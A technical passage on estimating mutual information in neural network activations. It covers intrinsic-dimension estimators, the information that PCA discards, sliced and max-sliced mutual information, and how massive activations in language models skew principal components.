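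Stronger noise can hide the plateau. In *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality*, Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) generated data with 500 coordinates from a few underlying variables, then added noise. The TwoNN and Levina–Bickel estimates tended to follow the ambient dimension instead of the number of underlying variables. In a test by Chun and colleagues, TwoNN also greatly overestimated the dimension of noisy data, while a local version of their corrected participation ratio came close to the true value. That version needs two noisy measurements of the same inputs.

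High dimension has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too low. The median ratio r₂/r₁ is 2^(1/d), which is 2 in one dimension, 1.07 in ten and 1.007 in a hundred. In high dimension the estimator therefore has to distinguish ratios very close to 1, and small departures from constant density can affect them more than the dimension does. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, report that TwoNN is accurate up to a dimension of about 20 and moderately too low above that, so they treat larger values as lower bounds. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, tested much higher dimensions and found that the underestimation grows drastically. Because noise pushes the estimate up and high dimension pushes it down, an estimate of 30 from noisy activations is not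 reliably an upper or a lower bound.

### Values measured in networks

Ansuini and colleagues made the first broad survey, covering 14 image classifiers. In nearly all of them, the TwoNN estimate rose in the early layers and then fell. It peaked at 100 to 120 in the VGG and ResNet families and ended between about 12 and 25 in the last hidden layer, which had 512 to 4,096 units. Networks with lower estimates in that last layer made fewer errors on new images.

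They also compared these values with a linear measure. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, TwoNN estimated a dimension of about 18, but it took about 200 principal components to explain 90% of the variance. To check that curvature caused the gap, they generated Gaussian data with the same covariance as the activations. Its estimated dimension was about a hundred times higher and kept growing with the sample size, as one would expect if PCA had missed a curved, low-dimensional structure in the activations.

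Language models give similar results. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports TwoNN peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models with 768 to 2,048 coordinates per layer, so the estimated dimension is 1–3% of the ambient one. These values lie where TwoNN starts to underestimate the dimension, so their close agreement may hide real differences between the models. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) examined larger models, with more than 3,500 coordinates per layer, and again found estimates orders of magnitude below the ambient dimension. The estimates peaked in the middle layers and, in some models, again near the end.

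The choice of points and the estimator both affect what an estimate of intrinsic dimension measures. The larger-model study used the last token of many texts. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, instead measured the dimension of the token representations within a single prompt. This dimension also peaked in early to middle layers and correlated strongly with how unpredictable the text was for the model. A researcher who compresses last-token activations cannot use this second kind of measurement to choose the code width.

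Even with the same kind of points, the mix of words can reverse a comparison of dimension estimates. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, applied GRIDE with k = 128 to 10,000 activations from Qwen3-8B. Nouns had higher estimates than prepositions in nearly every layer, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each kind, with 400 occurrences per word, prepositions had the higher estimates.

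They attribute this to activations for the same word clustering together. If every word occurs m times, a neighbourhood of fewer than m points can stay inside one word's cluster, and the estimate reflects how that word's activations vary with context. A larger neighbourhood must include other words, so the estimate starts to reflect the arrangement of the vocabulary. The change starts when the number of different words reaches N/k, which is 78 for N = 10,000 samples and k = 128. In the unmatched comparison, each preposition occurred more than 200 times on average and each noun fewer than four times, so the two estimates reflected different properties. The predicted change appeared in all eight language models that Osman and colleagues tested, although the clusters became less distinct in the last layers.

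Schulte and Rügamer raise the more basic objection that the rise in early layers cannot be a rise in intrinsic dimension. In d dimensions, the probability of falling within a small distance r of a point shrinks like r^d. Nearly all standard layers are Lipschitz, meaning they stretch distances by at most some fixed factor L, so they send everything within r of an input to within L·r of its output. The probability around the output therefore cannot shrink faster than it does around the input, and the dimension cannot increase.

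This argument works directly for image classifiers, where each layer is a function of the previous one. In a language model, attention also brings in information from earlier tokens, so the last token's activation depends on more than its own activation in the previous layer. Schulte and Rügamer give a separate argument for this case. A model with a finite vocabulary has only countably many possible inputs, and a countable set of points has dimension zero. The exact intrinsic dimension of a language model's activations is therefore zero in every layer, and estimates such as 20 describe the spacing of samples at a particular scale.

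Several mechanisms could produce the observed rise in estimated dimension. Schulte and Rügamer found in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B that the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts in early layers. The ratios of these distances then move towards 1, which raises the estimated dimension. The estimates also closely followed the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes another possibility. If one coordinate is stretched far more than the others, a finite sample looks like a line and the measured dimension is 1. A later layer that undoes the stretching would appear to add dimensions.

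These values are therefore a rough guide for choosing a code width. They suggest that activations occupy far fewer dimensions than their space has, but do not establish that exactly 20 coordinates would describe them.

### Why the intrinsic dimension can be too narrow

A code can lose information even if its width equals the exact intrinsic dimension of the data. For example, photographs from a camera that turns on the spot form a closed loop, because the camera returns to its first view after a full turn. If every direction looks different, the loop is a deformed circle with intrinsic dimension 1, but no continuous encoder can give every point on it a different number.

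To see why, let E(θ) be the code at angle θ, and consider the difference between opposite points:

g(θ) = E(θ) − E(θ + 180°)

Half a turn later, the two points have swapped places, so g has the same size and the opposite sign. Since g is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, and there the encoder gives two opposite points the same code. One such pair has probability zero and would not affect MI, but the encoder merges many more points than that. Around the circle, the code must go from its lowest value to its highest and back, so it takes every value in between at least twice.

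The circle satisfies the strict manifold hypothesis with one coordinate, the angle, if one ignores a single point. The angle is a lossless code, but it jumps from 360° to 0°, and a continuous encoder cannot reproduce that jump. The result of Butakov and colleagues for invertible encoders is correct, but it does not apply to continuous encoders of width one on this dataset, because none of them is invertible.

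How much information this costs depends on the encoder. Let X be uniform on the circle and let Y be a measurement of the angle that is precise enough to show which half X is in. An encoder that keeps only the horizontal coordinate merges each point in the upper half with its mirror image in the lower half, and loses 1 bit. An encoder could instead climb steadily over 99% of the circle and return over the remaining 1%. Each code value would then have one likely origin and one unlikely one, and the loss would be at most

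−0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.056 nats

A steeper return reduces the loss further but never to zero. Two coordinates eliminate the loss. For smooth encoders, the dependence dimension here is 2, higher than the intrinsic dimension.

Hassler Whitney proved in 1944 that 2d coordinates are always enough to represent a smooth d-dimensional manifold without merging any points. A circle (d = 1) needs all 2d coordinates, but some manifolds need fewer, such as the torus (d = 2), which fits in three. The theorem guarantees that a suitable code exists, but training may not find it.

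If activations had an intrinsic dimension of 20, a code that preserved all of their structure would need between 20 and 40 coordinates. That is too many for KSG, which failed at 13 or more coordinates in the test by Gowri and colleagues. A low intrinsic dimension is therefore often still too high for KSG, and using a much shorter code means assuming that the dependence dimension is also low.

### The dimension of the dependence

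The dependence dimension is a property of a pair of variables, so it cannot be measured from X alone. Gulati and colleagues call it the task-relevant dimension and give the example of a moving body, where the variables that predict its future position differ from those that describe its shape.

The dependence dimension of the same activations X can vary greatly with the choice of Y. If Y is a class label and the classes never overlap, a single number identifying the class preserves all the MI, even though MNIST images of the digit 2 alone have an intrinsic dimension of about 13. If Y is the next layer plus a little noise, and that layer is an invertible function of X, a code that preserves all the MI must identify X completely, so it needs at least as many dimensions as the intrinsic dimension of X. Short codes are therefore easier to justify for MI with a label than for MI between neighbouring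 layers.

A low-dimensional dependence can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate MI. Abdelaleem and colleagues generated pairs of vectors with 500 coordinates each by passing ten correlated pairs of hidden variables through random networks. The MI between the vectors was 4 bits, and neural estimators came close to it with 256 samples. With 100 pairs of hidden variables and the same 4 bits, the estimates recovered only part of the MI even with about 100,000 samples, and with 500 pairs they remained far too low.

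However, these experiments do not isolate the dependence dimension, because the hidden variables determine the vectors completely and so the intrinsic dimension changed too. The signal also weakened, from 0.4 bits per pair of hidden variables to 0.04 and then 0.008. The noise experiments by Gulati and colleagues separate the two dimensions better. Noise in all 500 coordinates raises the intrinsic dimension to 500 but adds nothing that the two vectors share. Widening the code until the estimated MI stopped rising still gave the correct dependence dimensions, 4 in one dataset and 1 in another, although the MI itself fell as the noise increased.

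## Principal components and random projections

PCA is among the simplest encoders for activations. It uses only the activations X, so the method does not favour the information that X shares with Y.

The variance of X along a unit vector b is bᵀΣb, where Σ is the covariance matrix of X. PCA finds the direction with the largest variance, then the direction with the largest variance among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of Σ, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues. A code of width n' consists of the projections of X onto the first n' directions. *A guide to choosing data compression methods for cosmological inference* (2026) explains that this choice also minimises the squared reconstruction error, because the total variance is fixed and any variance the code does not keep becomes error. The guide adds that PCA loses MI with the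 quantities of interest in most cases, because nothing aligns those quantities with the directions of greatest variance.

Researchers often choose the code width by adding components until the MI estimate stops rising. In *Predicting Through Generation* (2025), which applies PCA to a language model's token representations, the estimate on one question-answering dataset rose from 0.593 with one component to 0.661 with ten, then levelled off. Such a plateau is weak evidence that the code retains all the relevant information, because more may lie in much lower-ranked components, or the estimator may fail to detect it as the code gets wider.

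### Why variance is a poor guide to information

Butakov and colleagues prove that PCA can lose any amount of MI by constructing an example from three Gaussian variables. Choose the amount to lose, κ nats. Let X = (X1, X2), where X1 has variance 1 and X2 has a smaller variance s. Let Y have correlation ρ with X2, where

ρ = √(1 − e^(−2κ))

and let X1 be independent of X2 and Y together. Only X2 is informative about Y, so the Gaussian formula gives

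I(X;Y) = −½ ln(1 − ρ²) = −½ ln(e^(−2κ)) = κ

PCA with a code width of one keeps X1, which has zero MI with Y, so the loss is κ. This loss does not depend on the variance s, so X2 can make up an arbitrarily small share of the total variance. (The covariance between X2 and Y printed in the original proof lacks a factor of √s. Setting the correlation directly avoids this error.)

Suppose X = (X1, X2), where X1 has variance 100 and X2 has variance 1, and Y has correlation 0.9 with X2. The first principal component keeps 100/101 of the variance, or 99%, but none of the 0.83 nats (1.20 bits) of mutual information between X and Y. *The Risk Shadow of Principal Component Analysis* (2026) proves a similar result for class labels. If the components are all independent and the label depends only on discarded ones, the class probabilities given the retained components equal the overall class frequencies,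 so no classifier can do better with them than without them.

The independence condition matters because PCA guarantees only that components are uncorrelated. For example, let U be a standard Gaussian variable, and let X1 = 10U and X2 = (U² − 1)/√2. These have variances 100 and 1 and are uncorrelated, but X1 determines X2. If Y is a noisy copy of X2, then X2 contains all the information about Y, but discarding X2 and keeping only X1 loses none of that information.

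Curvature can cause losses even when no direction has low variance. The earlier curve has coordinates √2·cos t, √2·cos 2t and so on up to √2·cos 1000t. If the last coordinate is enlarged by 1%, PCA with a code width of one keeps only that coordinate, which takes each of its values at 1,000 equally likely points on the curve. If Y is a very precise copy of t, the loss is close to ln 1000, or 6.9 nats. Keeping the first coordinate instead would lose nothing. In synthetic tests by Butakov and colleagues, autoencoders did only slightly better than PCA on images of simple shapes, but PCA was very lossy on a strongly curved manifold.

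PCA also depends on units, whereas MI does not, as in the earlier example of two layers that differed only in scale. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation removes this dependence but gives a neuron that outputs only faint noise the same weight as any other. Whitening also removes the correlations, which makes the variance equal in every direction, so PCA can no longer rank directions by variance. These examples show what can happen, but how much information trained networks keep in low-variance directions is an empirical question.

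### A bound for noisy activations

Noise in the activations limits how much information a low-variance direction can contain. Let T be the noise-free activations, with n coordinates, and let Z be Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each coordinate, independent of T and Y together. PCA splits T + Z into a kept part K with n' coordinates and a discarded part D with n − n'. By the chain rule, the loss is

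I(T + Z;Y) − I(K;Y) = I(D;Y | K) = h(D | K) − h(D | K, Y)

where h is differential entropy, the version of entropy for variables with a density. Two inequalities turn this into a bound:

- Knowing K cannot increase the entropy of D, and among variables with a given covariance the Gaussian has the highest entropy. If λᵢ is the noise-free variance in direction i, then h(D | K) is at most the sum of ½ ln(2πe(λᵢ + σ²)) over the discarded directions.
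- Someone who knew T as well as K and Y would still not know the noise in D. So h(D | K, Y) is at least the entropy of that noise, ((n − n')/2) · ln(2πeσ²).

Subtracting gives

0 ≤ loss ≤ ½ · Σ ln(1 + λᵢ/σ²) ≤ ((n − n')/2) · ln(1 + λ/σ²)

where the sum runs over the discarded directions and λ is the largest discarded variance. Greenewald and colleagues used both inequalities to bound the change in entropy under PCA. The looser bound on the right is the one from Butakov and colleagues given earlier. If PCA compresses Y as well, and Y has independent noise of its own, the second encoder adds a similar term.

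The looser bound can be large even when every discarded direction looks negligible. With 4,096 coordinates, a code width of 100 and λ equal to 1% of the noise variance, it is 1,998 · ln 1.01, or about 19.9 nats. This is uninformative for a label with ten classes, because the MI cannot exceed 2.3 nats. The sum over individual variances can be much smaller. If the discarded variances start at the same 1%, the sum is about 1.9 nats when they fall in inverse proportion to their rank and about 0.5 nats when they fall in inverse proportion to its square.

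Reducing the noise makes the bound useless. In the table, the standard deviation of the noise falls by a factor of ten from each row to the next, while the activations stay the same.

| λ/σ² | Looser bound on the loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 19.9 |
| 1 | 1,385 |
| 100 | 9,221 |

With less noise, a discarded direction can contain finer detail about Y, and the bound has to allow for a Y that depends on all of it. The network's input is one such Y, because it determines T and leaves only the noise uncertain. If Y is the input and the noisy activations are Gaussian, both inequalities become equalities and the loss equals the sum. For other choices of Y, the bound can be much larger than the actual loss. Adding noise with σ = 0.1 to the example with variances 100 and 1 gives a bound of 2.31 nats, while the actual loss is 0.81. As the noise approaches zero, the bound grows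 without limit, but the loss never exceeds 0.83.

The best argument for PCA also comes from the case where Y is the input. *Max-Sliced Mutual Information* (Tsur, Goldfeld and Greenewald, 2023) shows that PCA maximises the entropy of the code when the data are Gaussian. The MI between the code and the input is that entropy minus the entropy of the noise, and the noise entropy is the same for every set of n' perpendicular directions. For noisy Gaussian activations, PCA therefore keeps as much information about the input as any such projection can. The argument does not apply to labels, which may depend on any direction.

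The usual report of explained variance cannot replace the bound. Since ln(1 + x) is at most x, the loss is at most the total discarded variance divided by 2σ². This limit depends on the discarded variance relative to the noise, whereas explained variance measures it relative to the total variance. Suppose 4,096 coordinates have an average variance of 1 and 100 components explain 99% of the total variance. With σ = 0.1, the sum could still be as high as 1,400 nats.

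Greenewald and colleagues also bound the total error of an entropy estimate made after PCA. They fit PCA on half of the samples and estimate the entropy from the other half. The term for estimating the code's entropy shrinks as the inverse square root of the sample size, and its constant grows exponentially with the code width instead of the ambient dimension. Another term grows with the square root of the total discarded variance, and adding samples does not remove it. The bound also requires a gap between the smallest kept eigenvalue and the largest discarded one. If these are almost equal, which direction PCA keeps depends on chance differences between samples.

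The test data for the method were pairs of 100-coordinate vectors generated from a shared low-dimensional Gaussian signal. Mutual information estimates detected the dependence much better after PCA than on the full vectors. But the separate noise in each vector had a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the shared signal supplied nearly all the variance and PCA was almost certain to retain it.

Butakov and colleagues reduced each layer of an MNIST classifier to four principal components, because PCA was faster than an autoencoder and not significantly worse in that case. Their network used multiplicative noise (Gaussian dropout), so the bound for added noise does not directly apply to it.

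### Random projections

Gowri and colleagues describe a case that is hard for any encoder trained on only one of the two variables. Each variable is a vector with thousands of independent coordinates, and only one coordinate of the first vector is dependent on a coordinate of the second. If all coordinates have equal variance, the principal components of a finite sample are arbitrary, so PCA is in effect a random projection onto perpendicular directions drawn uniformly.

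The cost is easy to calculate. Let X have n independent Gaussian coordinates with equal variance, and let Y be a single number that has correlation ρ with one of them. A random projection onto k directions keeps a fraction b of the squared length of that coordinate's axis, and b averages k/n. The code's MI with Y is

−½ ln(1 − bρ²)

With n = 4,096 and ρ = 0.9, the original MI is 0.83 nats. A single random direction keeps about 0.0001 nats on average, and 100 directions keep about 0.01. Even 2,048 directions, half the total, keep only about 0.26 nats, because the informative coordinate is mixed with many uninformative ones.

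*Curse of Slicing* (Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues, 2025) proves that if both variables lie exactly in linear subspaces with fewer than k dimensions, random projections onto k directions preserve all the MI with probability one. The projection is then invertible on the data, even if the ambient dimension is in the thousands. PCA would also lose no MI in this case. Noise outside the subspaces breaks the guarantee for both methods.

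### Sliced mutual information

One random projection may be unlucky, so Goldfeld and Greenewald (2021), in *Sliced Mutual Information*, average over many of them. They define sliced MI as

SI(X;Y) = average of I(θᵀX; φᵀY)

where θ and φ are independent random unit vectors. If Y is a single number, it needs no projection. To estimate sliced MI, one draws m pairs of directions, projects the samples onto each pair, runs an ordinary estimator such as KSG on the resulting pairs of numbers, and averages the results. Each estimate involves only two dimensions, so the curse of dimensionality largely disappears. Averaging over a finite number of slices adds an error of at most M/(2√m), where M is the largest MI of any slice.

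Sliced MI is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. This property requires projecting X and Y onto separate directions. Suppose X consists of two independent standard Gaussian variables, X1 and X2, and Y = (X2, −X1), which is X rotated by a quarter turn. X determines Y, but projecting both onto the same direction always gives two independent numbers, so the MI between the projections is zero.

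By the data-processing inequality, no slice has more MI than the original variables, so sliced MI is a lower bound on MI. The bound can be extremely weak. In the example with one informative coordinate out of 4,096, sliced MI is 0.0001 nats, the average MI kept by a single random direction. If Y also has 4,096 coordinates and only one is informative, sliced MI falls to about 0.00000002 nats. Goldfeld and Greenewald stress that sliced MI is a different measure of dependence and should not be used as a proxy for MI. Gowri and colleagues add that its values lack MI's usual interpretation in bits.

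Unlike MI, sliced MI depends on the scale of the coordinates. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent Gaussian variables with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and the single number Y has correlation ρ with X2 alone. Averaging over all directions gives

SI(X;Y) = ln [ (s₁ + s₂) / (s₁ + s₂√(1 − ρ²)) ]

The table keeps s₁ = 10 and ρ = 0.9 and changes only the scale of X2.

| s₂ | True MI (nats) | Sliced MI (nats) | MI after PCA, code width 1 (nats) |
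|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

In the first row, which uses the same setting as the earlier PCA example, sliced MI detects the dependence that PCA misses completely. Rescaling X2 is invertible and adds no information, but it raises sliced MI more than tenfold, so sliced MI violates the data-processing inequality.

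Goldfeld and Greenewald regard this as useful because a transformation that raises sliced MI makes information easier to extract. They paired MNIST images of zeros and ones so that the two images in a pair shared only their class, which limited the MI to 1 bit. The estimated sliced MI was 0.075 bits after a random linear map to ten coordinates and 0.68 bits after they optimised the map. Optimising the map on independent pairs gave only 0.03 bits, so overfitting explains little of the increase.

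Semenenko and colleagues dispute that a rise in sliced MI means that information has become easier to extract. They consider two Gaussian vectors with d coordinates each, in which every coordinate of X has correlation ρ with the matching coordinate of Y and with nothing else. Their formulas give these values:

| d | MI at ρ = 0.9 (nats) | Sliced MI at ρ = 0.9 (nats) | Limit of sliced MI as ρ approaches 1 (nats) |
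|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | infinite |
| 2 | 1.66 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 0.046 | 0.059 |
| 4,096 | 3,401 | 0.0001 | 0.00012 |

MI grows with every added pair, but sliced MI shrinks towards zero, because two random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular and the projections onto them are nearly independent. Sliced MI also saturates as ρ approaches 1. With ten pairs, raising ρ from 0.9 towards 1 makes MI grow without limit from 8.3 nats, but sliced MI rises by only about 0.013 nats. The upper limit of sliced MI is eight times higher for vectors with 512 coordinates than for vectors with 4,096, so a difference in sliced MI between a narrow layer and a wide one may reflect only their widths. In simulations with several non-Gaussian distributions, Semenenko and colleagues found the same saturation and a similar decline with dimension.

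The sliced MI of 4,096 correlated pairs, 0.0001 nats, is exactly the same as in the earlier example, where the single number Y depended on one coordinate out of 4,096. The original MI was 3,401 nats for the pairs and 0.83 nats for the earlier example. *InfoAtlas* (2026) similarly compares dependence concentrated in one coordinate with dependence spread over many. It also warns that projection can obscure a nonlinear dependence that is clear in the full space by mixing it with irrelevant variation.

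Sliced MI favours redundancy. Semenenko and colleagues show this by replacing all coordinates of each vector with copies of its first. With ten pairs of coordinates, MI falls from 8.3 to 0.83 nats, but sliced MI rises from 0.046 to 0.83 because every direction gives the same information. They found the same reversal with five strongly correlated coordinates sent through a noisy channel. Whitening the coordinates first gave an MI of 7.5 nats and a sliced MI of 0.17, while scaling them to equal variance, which left them nearly identical, gave 3.0 and 1.8. When they trained an encoder on MNIST to maximise the sliced MI between images and codes, the codes collapsed within ten epochs.

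### Wider slices and chosen slices

Projecting onto k directions instead of one recovers more information. Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *k-Sliced Mutual Information*, prove that the average never falls as k increases. If X and Y have the same number of coordinates, it reaches the full MI when k equals that number. In high dimensions, the value for Gaussian variables is approximately

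SI_k(X;Y) ≈ k² · (sum of squared covariances between X and Y) / (2 · total variance of X · total variance of Y)

provided that the correlations stay below 1 and no direction has vastly more variance than another. For one dependent pair among 4,096 with ρ = 0.9, this gives about 0.0000015 nats at k = 8 and 0.00024 nats at k = 100. Most of the MI is therefore still missing at a code width where KSG already fails.

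Detecting dependence is easier than measuring MI, and in their tests these averages detected it well even where ordinary MI estimates failed. Slices with k = 1 worked best when X and Y shared one feature, and k = 2 was generally best when they shared a two-dimensional signal, so choosing k well requires some idea of the shared signal's dimension. Semenenko and colleagues found that slices with k = 2 and k = 3 also saturate.

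Tsur and colleagues replace the average with a maximum. Their max-sliced MI is the largest MI between a k-dimensional linear projection of X and one of Y. For Gaussian variables, the best projections are those of canonical correlation analysis, which finds the most strongly correlated directions. In the example with one informative coordinate out of 4,096, max-sliced MI recovers all 0.83 nats with k = 1. Tsur and colleagues estimate it by adding the projections to a critic as a first linear layer and training both together. As with other encoders trained on both variables, a final estimate needs fresh samples.

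Like sliced MI, max-sliced MI is a lower bound on MI, but it can be much tighter. It still misses any dependence outside the k linear directions it uses. For ten separate pairs with ρ = 0.9, it gives 2.5 of the 8.3 nats at k = 3. In tests by Tsur and colleagues, it usually detected dependence better than the average over random slices when k was above 2. They warn that it may do worse when k is much smaller than the dimension of the shared signal.

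## Information in low-variance directions of trained networks

The Gaussian example in which PCA keeps 99% of the variance and none of the MI is artificial, but experiments show that trained networks can also carry useful information in low-variance directions. Small networks can compute two features equally well but give one of them ten times the variance of the other. In many large language models, most of the variance comes from a signal that contains very little information about the text.

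### Features with equal accuracy and unequal variance

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network on strings of 32 binary inputs to output both an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard feature, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. After training, the network got both features right on all held-out examples. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in a follow-up, *Representation biases*, that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard one only about 5%. Each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the network recovers both from this layer without error, so the layer has one bit of mutual information with each.

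In one of these networks, Lampinen and colleagues kept only the leading principal components of the layer. With two components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Chance accuracy doesn't prove that the MI is zero, because the output layer decodes the code in one fixed way, but the network could no longer use the information. Adding more easy features to the task pushed the hard feature into still later components, so networks with more features may need a wider code.

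The network used the hard feature's direction despite its small variance. Shifting the activations along that direction reversed the network's answers for the hard feature and left its answers for the easy feature unchanged. Reversing the answers for the hard feature also took a smaller shift than reversing those for the easy feature. Variance measures how far a feature moves the activations, but MI depends on whether that movement can be distinguished from other variation in the same direction.

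Part of the gap in variance between easy and hard features comes from the order in which they are learned, since training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Features also had less variance if they were rare in the training data or if a transformer had to output them later in a sequence. Easy features don't always have more variance than hard ones. Colour, the easiest feature, accounted for most variance in some image networks without residual connections, but shape, the hardest, had more variance in ResNets trained on the same task. A researcher who doesn't know which features a network computes therefore cannot predict which ones PCA will drop.

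### How massive activations take over the first component

These networks were small and their tasks were artificial. In large language models, a few enormous values create a more extreme imbalance. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named these values massive activations. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest recorded value was about 2,600, while the median magnitude was 0.2. They appeared in only two coordinates of this model, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the phenomenon as pervasive and traces it to a single input channel of one feed-forward layer in each model.

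A few such values are enough to determine the first principal component (PC1). Suppose a layer has 4,096 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, for a total variance of about 1,000. Now let one coordinate jump to 2,500 at one token in every 128 and stay near zero elsewhere. The jumps give it a variance of

(1/128) · (127/128) · 2,500² ≈ 48,000

which is 98% of the new total. PC1 then points along this coordinate and mainly records whether a token is one of the special ones. The entropy of that yes-or-no variable is only 0.046 nats, so it cannot share more than that with anything.

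Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a general lower bound for activations without the mean subtracted. If the squared length of the first token's vector is c times the sum of the squared lengths of all other tokens' vectors, a single direction holds at least c/(c + 1) of the total squared length. To test the cause, they removed the output of one feed-forward layer at the first token in LLaMA3 8B, and both the massive activations and the dominant direction disappeared.

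Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component (PC1) held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. They also trained classifiers to predict the sentiment, topic or emotion of short texts from activations averaged over up to 64 tokens. Random guessing would be right about 35% of the time across their four datasets.

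| Model | Variance in PC1 (%) | Accuracy, all directions (%) | Accuracy without PC1 (%) | Accuracy from PC1 alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 38.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 38.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 86.2 | 86.3 | 38.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3 | 86.4 | 86.6 | 39.8 |

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the directions with the remaining 0.1% of the variance are enough for full accuracy. The comparison is slightly biased against PC1 because the variance shares are for single tokens. Averaging over tokens makes the massive activations nearly the same for all texts, since every text has a first token.

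PC1 is more informative about some other variables. In Llama-3.1-8B, it explained 32% of the variation in how unexpected the next token was, while all the other directions together explained 19%. This is probably because PC1 marks the start of a text, where the next word is hard to guess. PC1 explained 1% of the variation in the current token's frequency, and the other directions explained 92%. If the variables were Gaussian, these last two figures would correspond to about 0.007 and 1.26 nats of mutual information.

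Outliers are not always this dominant. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest single coordinate accounted for about 9% of the variance on average, and the five largest for about 19%. Delisle and Tan found that PC1's share in Pythia-160M also varied by layer: it was 5% at the embedding, 93% in layers 3 to 5 and 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies it stayed at around 4–5%. Explained variance is therefore not comparable between layers of the same model.

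### Importance to the network is not information

Deleting a direction and measuring the model's performance can be a misleading test of whether the direction is informative. When Sun and colleagues set four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy at 69%. The model depends on these values, but they are nearly constant, and a constant has no MI with any other variable.

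Delisle and Tan ran a similar test on the first principal component (PC1). Replacing its value with the overall average raised the next-token loss of Llama-3.1-8B from 2.60 to 4.61 nats. Replacing it with the average for the token's position left the loss at 2.60, so the model needed only the part of PC1 that depends on position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the overall average raised the loss from 2.58 to 8.44 nats and the position average raised it to 4.44, so that model also uses variation in PC1 that position does not explain.

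### What this does to a PCA code

A dominant PC1 does little direct harm to PCA, because it takes up only one coordinate of the code and the remaining coordinates are exactly those that PCA would find after removing PC1. It is a bigger problem when explained variance is used to choose the code width. A 90% threshold would give a width of one for GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and these codes would be almost useless for the classification tasks above.

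Total explained variance can also make much wider codes look better than they are. In Llama-3.1-8B, PC1 and the next 64 components together explain about 98% of the total variance but miss 69% of the variance outside PC1. Delisle and Tan found that this missing share ranged from 34% to 74% across nine models. These 65 dimensions are already far more than KSG can handle.

Leaving out the first token of each text greatly reduces the first principal component's share of variance in some models. The share fell from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. It fell only from 99.9% to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B, so massive activations must also occur at other tokens in those two models. Using only the last token of each text also excludes the first token, but the last token may be a full stop, which has massive activations in some models.

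### What standardising repairs

Standardising means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, tested it on GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four older language models with 768 coordinates per layer. They measured the similarity of two tokens by the angle between their activation vectors, and found that one to five "rogue" coordinates dominated the result. After they removed one coordinate from XLNet's final layer, the new similarities explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones. Yet setting the dominant coordinates to zero barely changed the predictions of XLNet or GPT-2.

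After standardising, the similarities agreed better with human judgements of word similarity in all but the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue coordinates also had exceptionally high variance. PCA always subtracts the mean, so standardising first affects its result only through the division by the standard deviation.

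In the example with 4,096 coordinates, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation reduces the outlier coordinate's share of the variance from 98% to 1/4,096. But the outlier coordinate's standard deviation is 220, almost entirely because of its rare jumps, so the division also shrinks its ordinary variation from 0.5 to about 0.002. That variation then has almost no influence on which directions PCA keeps.

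Standardising gives every coordinate the same variance, but directions that combine several coordinates can still differ in variance. If 50 coordinates all repeat one signal, their shared direction has a variance of 50 after standardising, while a signal confined to one coordinate has a variance of 1, so PCA still keeps the repeated signal first. The networks with easy and hard features have this kind of redundancy. Lampinen and colleagues found that most units responded to the easy feature, and that even units encoding the hard feature tended to respond more to the easy one. Standardising is therefore unlikely to bring the hard feature into the leading components.

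Researchers can also scale every token's vector to the same length, which limits any one token's influence. *OffQ* (2026), which uses PCA to isolate outliers so that models can run at lower numerical precision, reports that the leading direction of the scaled vectors shifts away from the outliers because ordinary tokens are so numerous. This shift makes outliers harder to isolate but benefits PCA codes. Scaling discards each vector's length, but the researcher can keep it as one extra coordinate.

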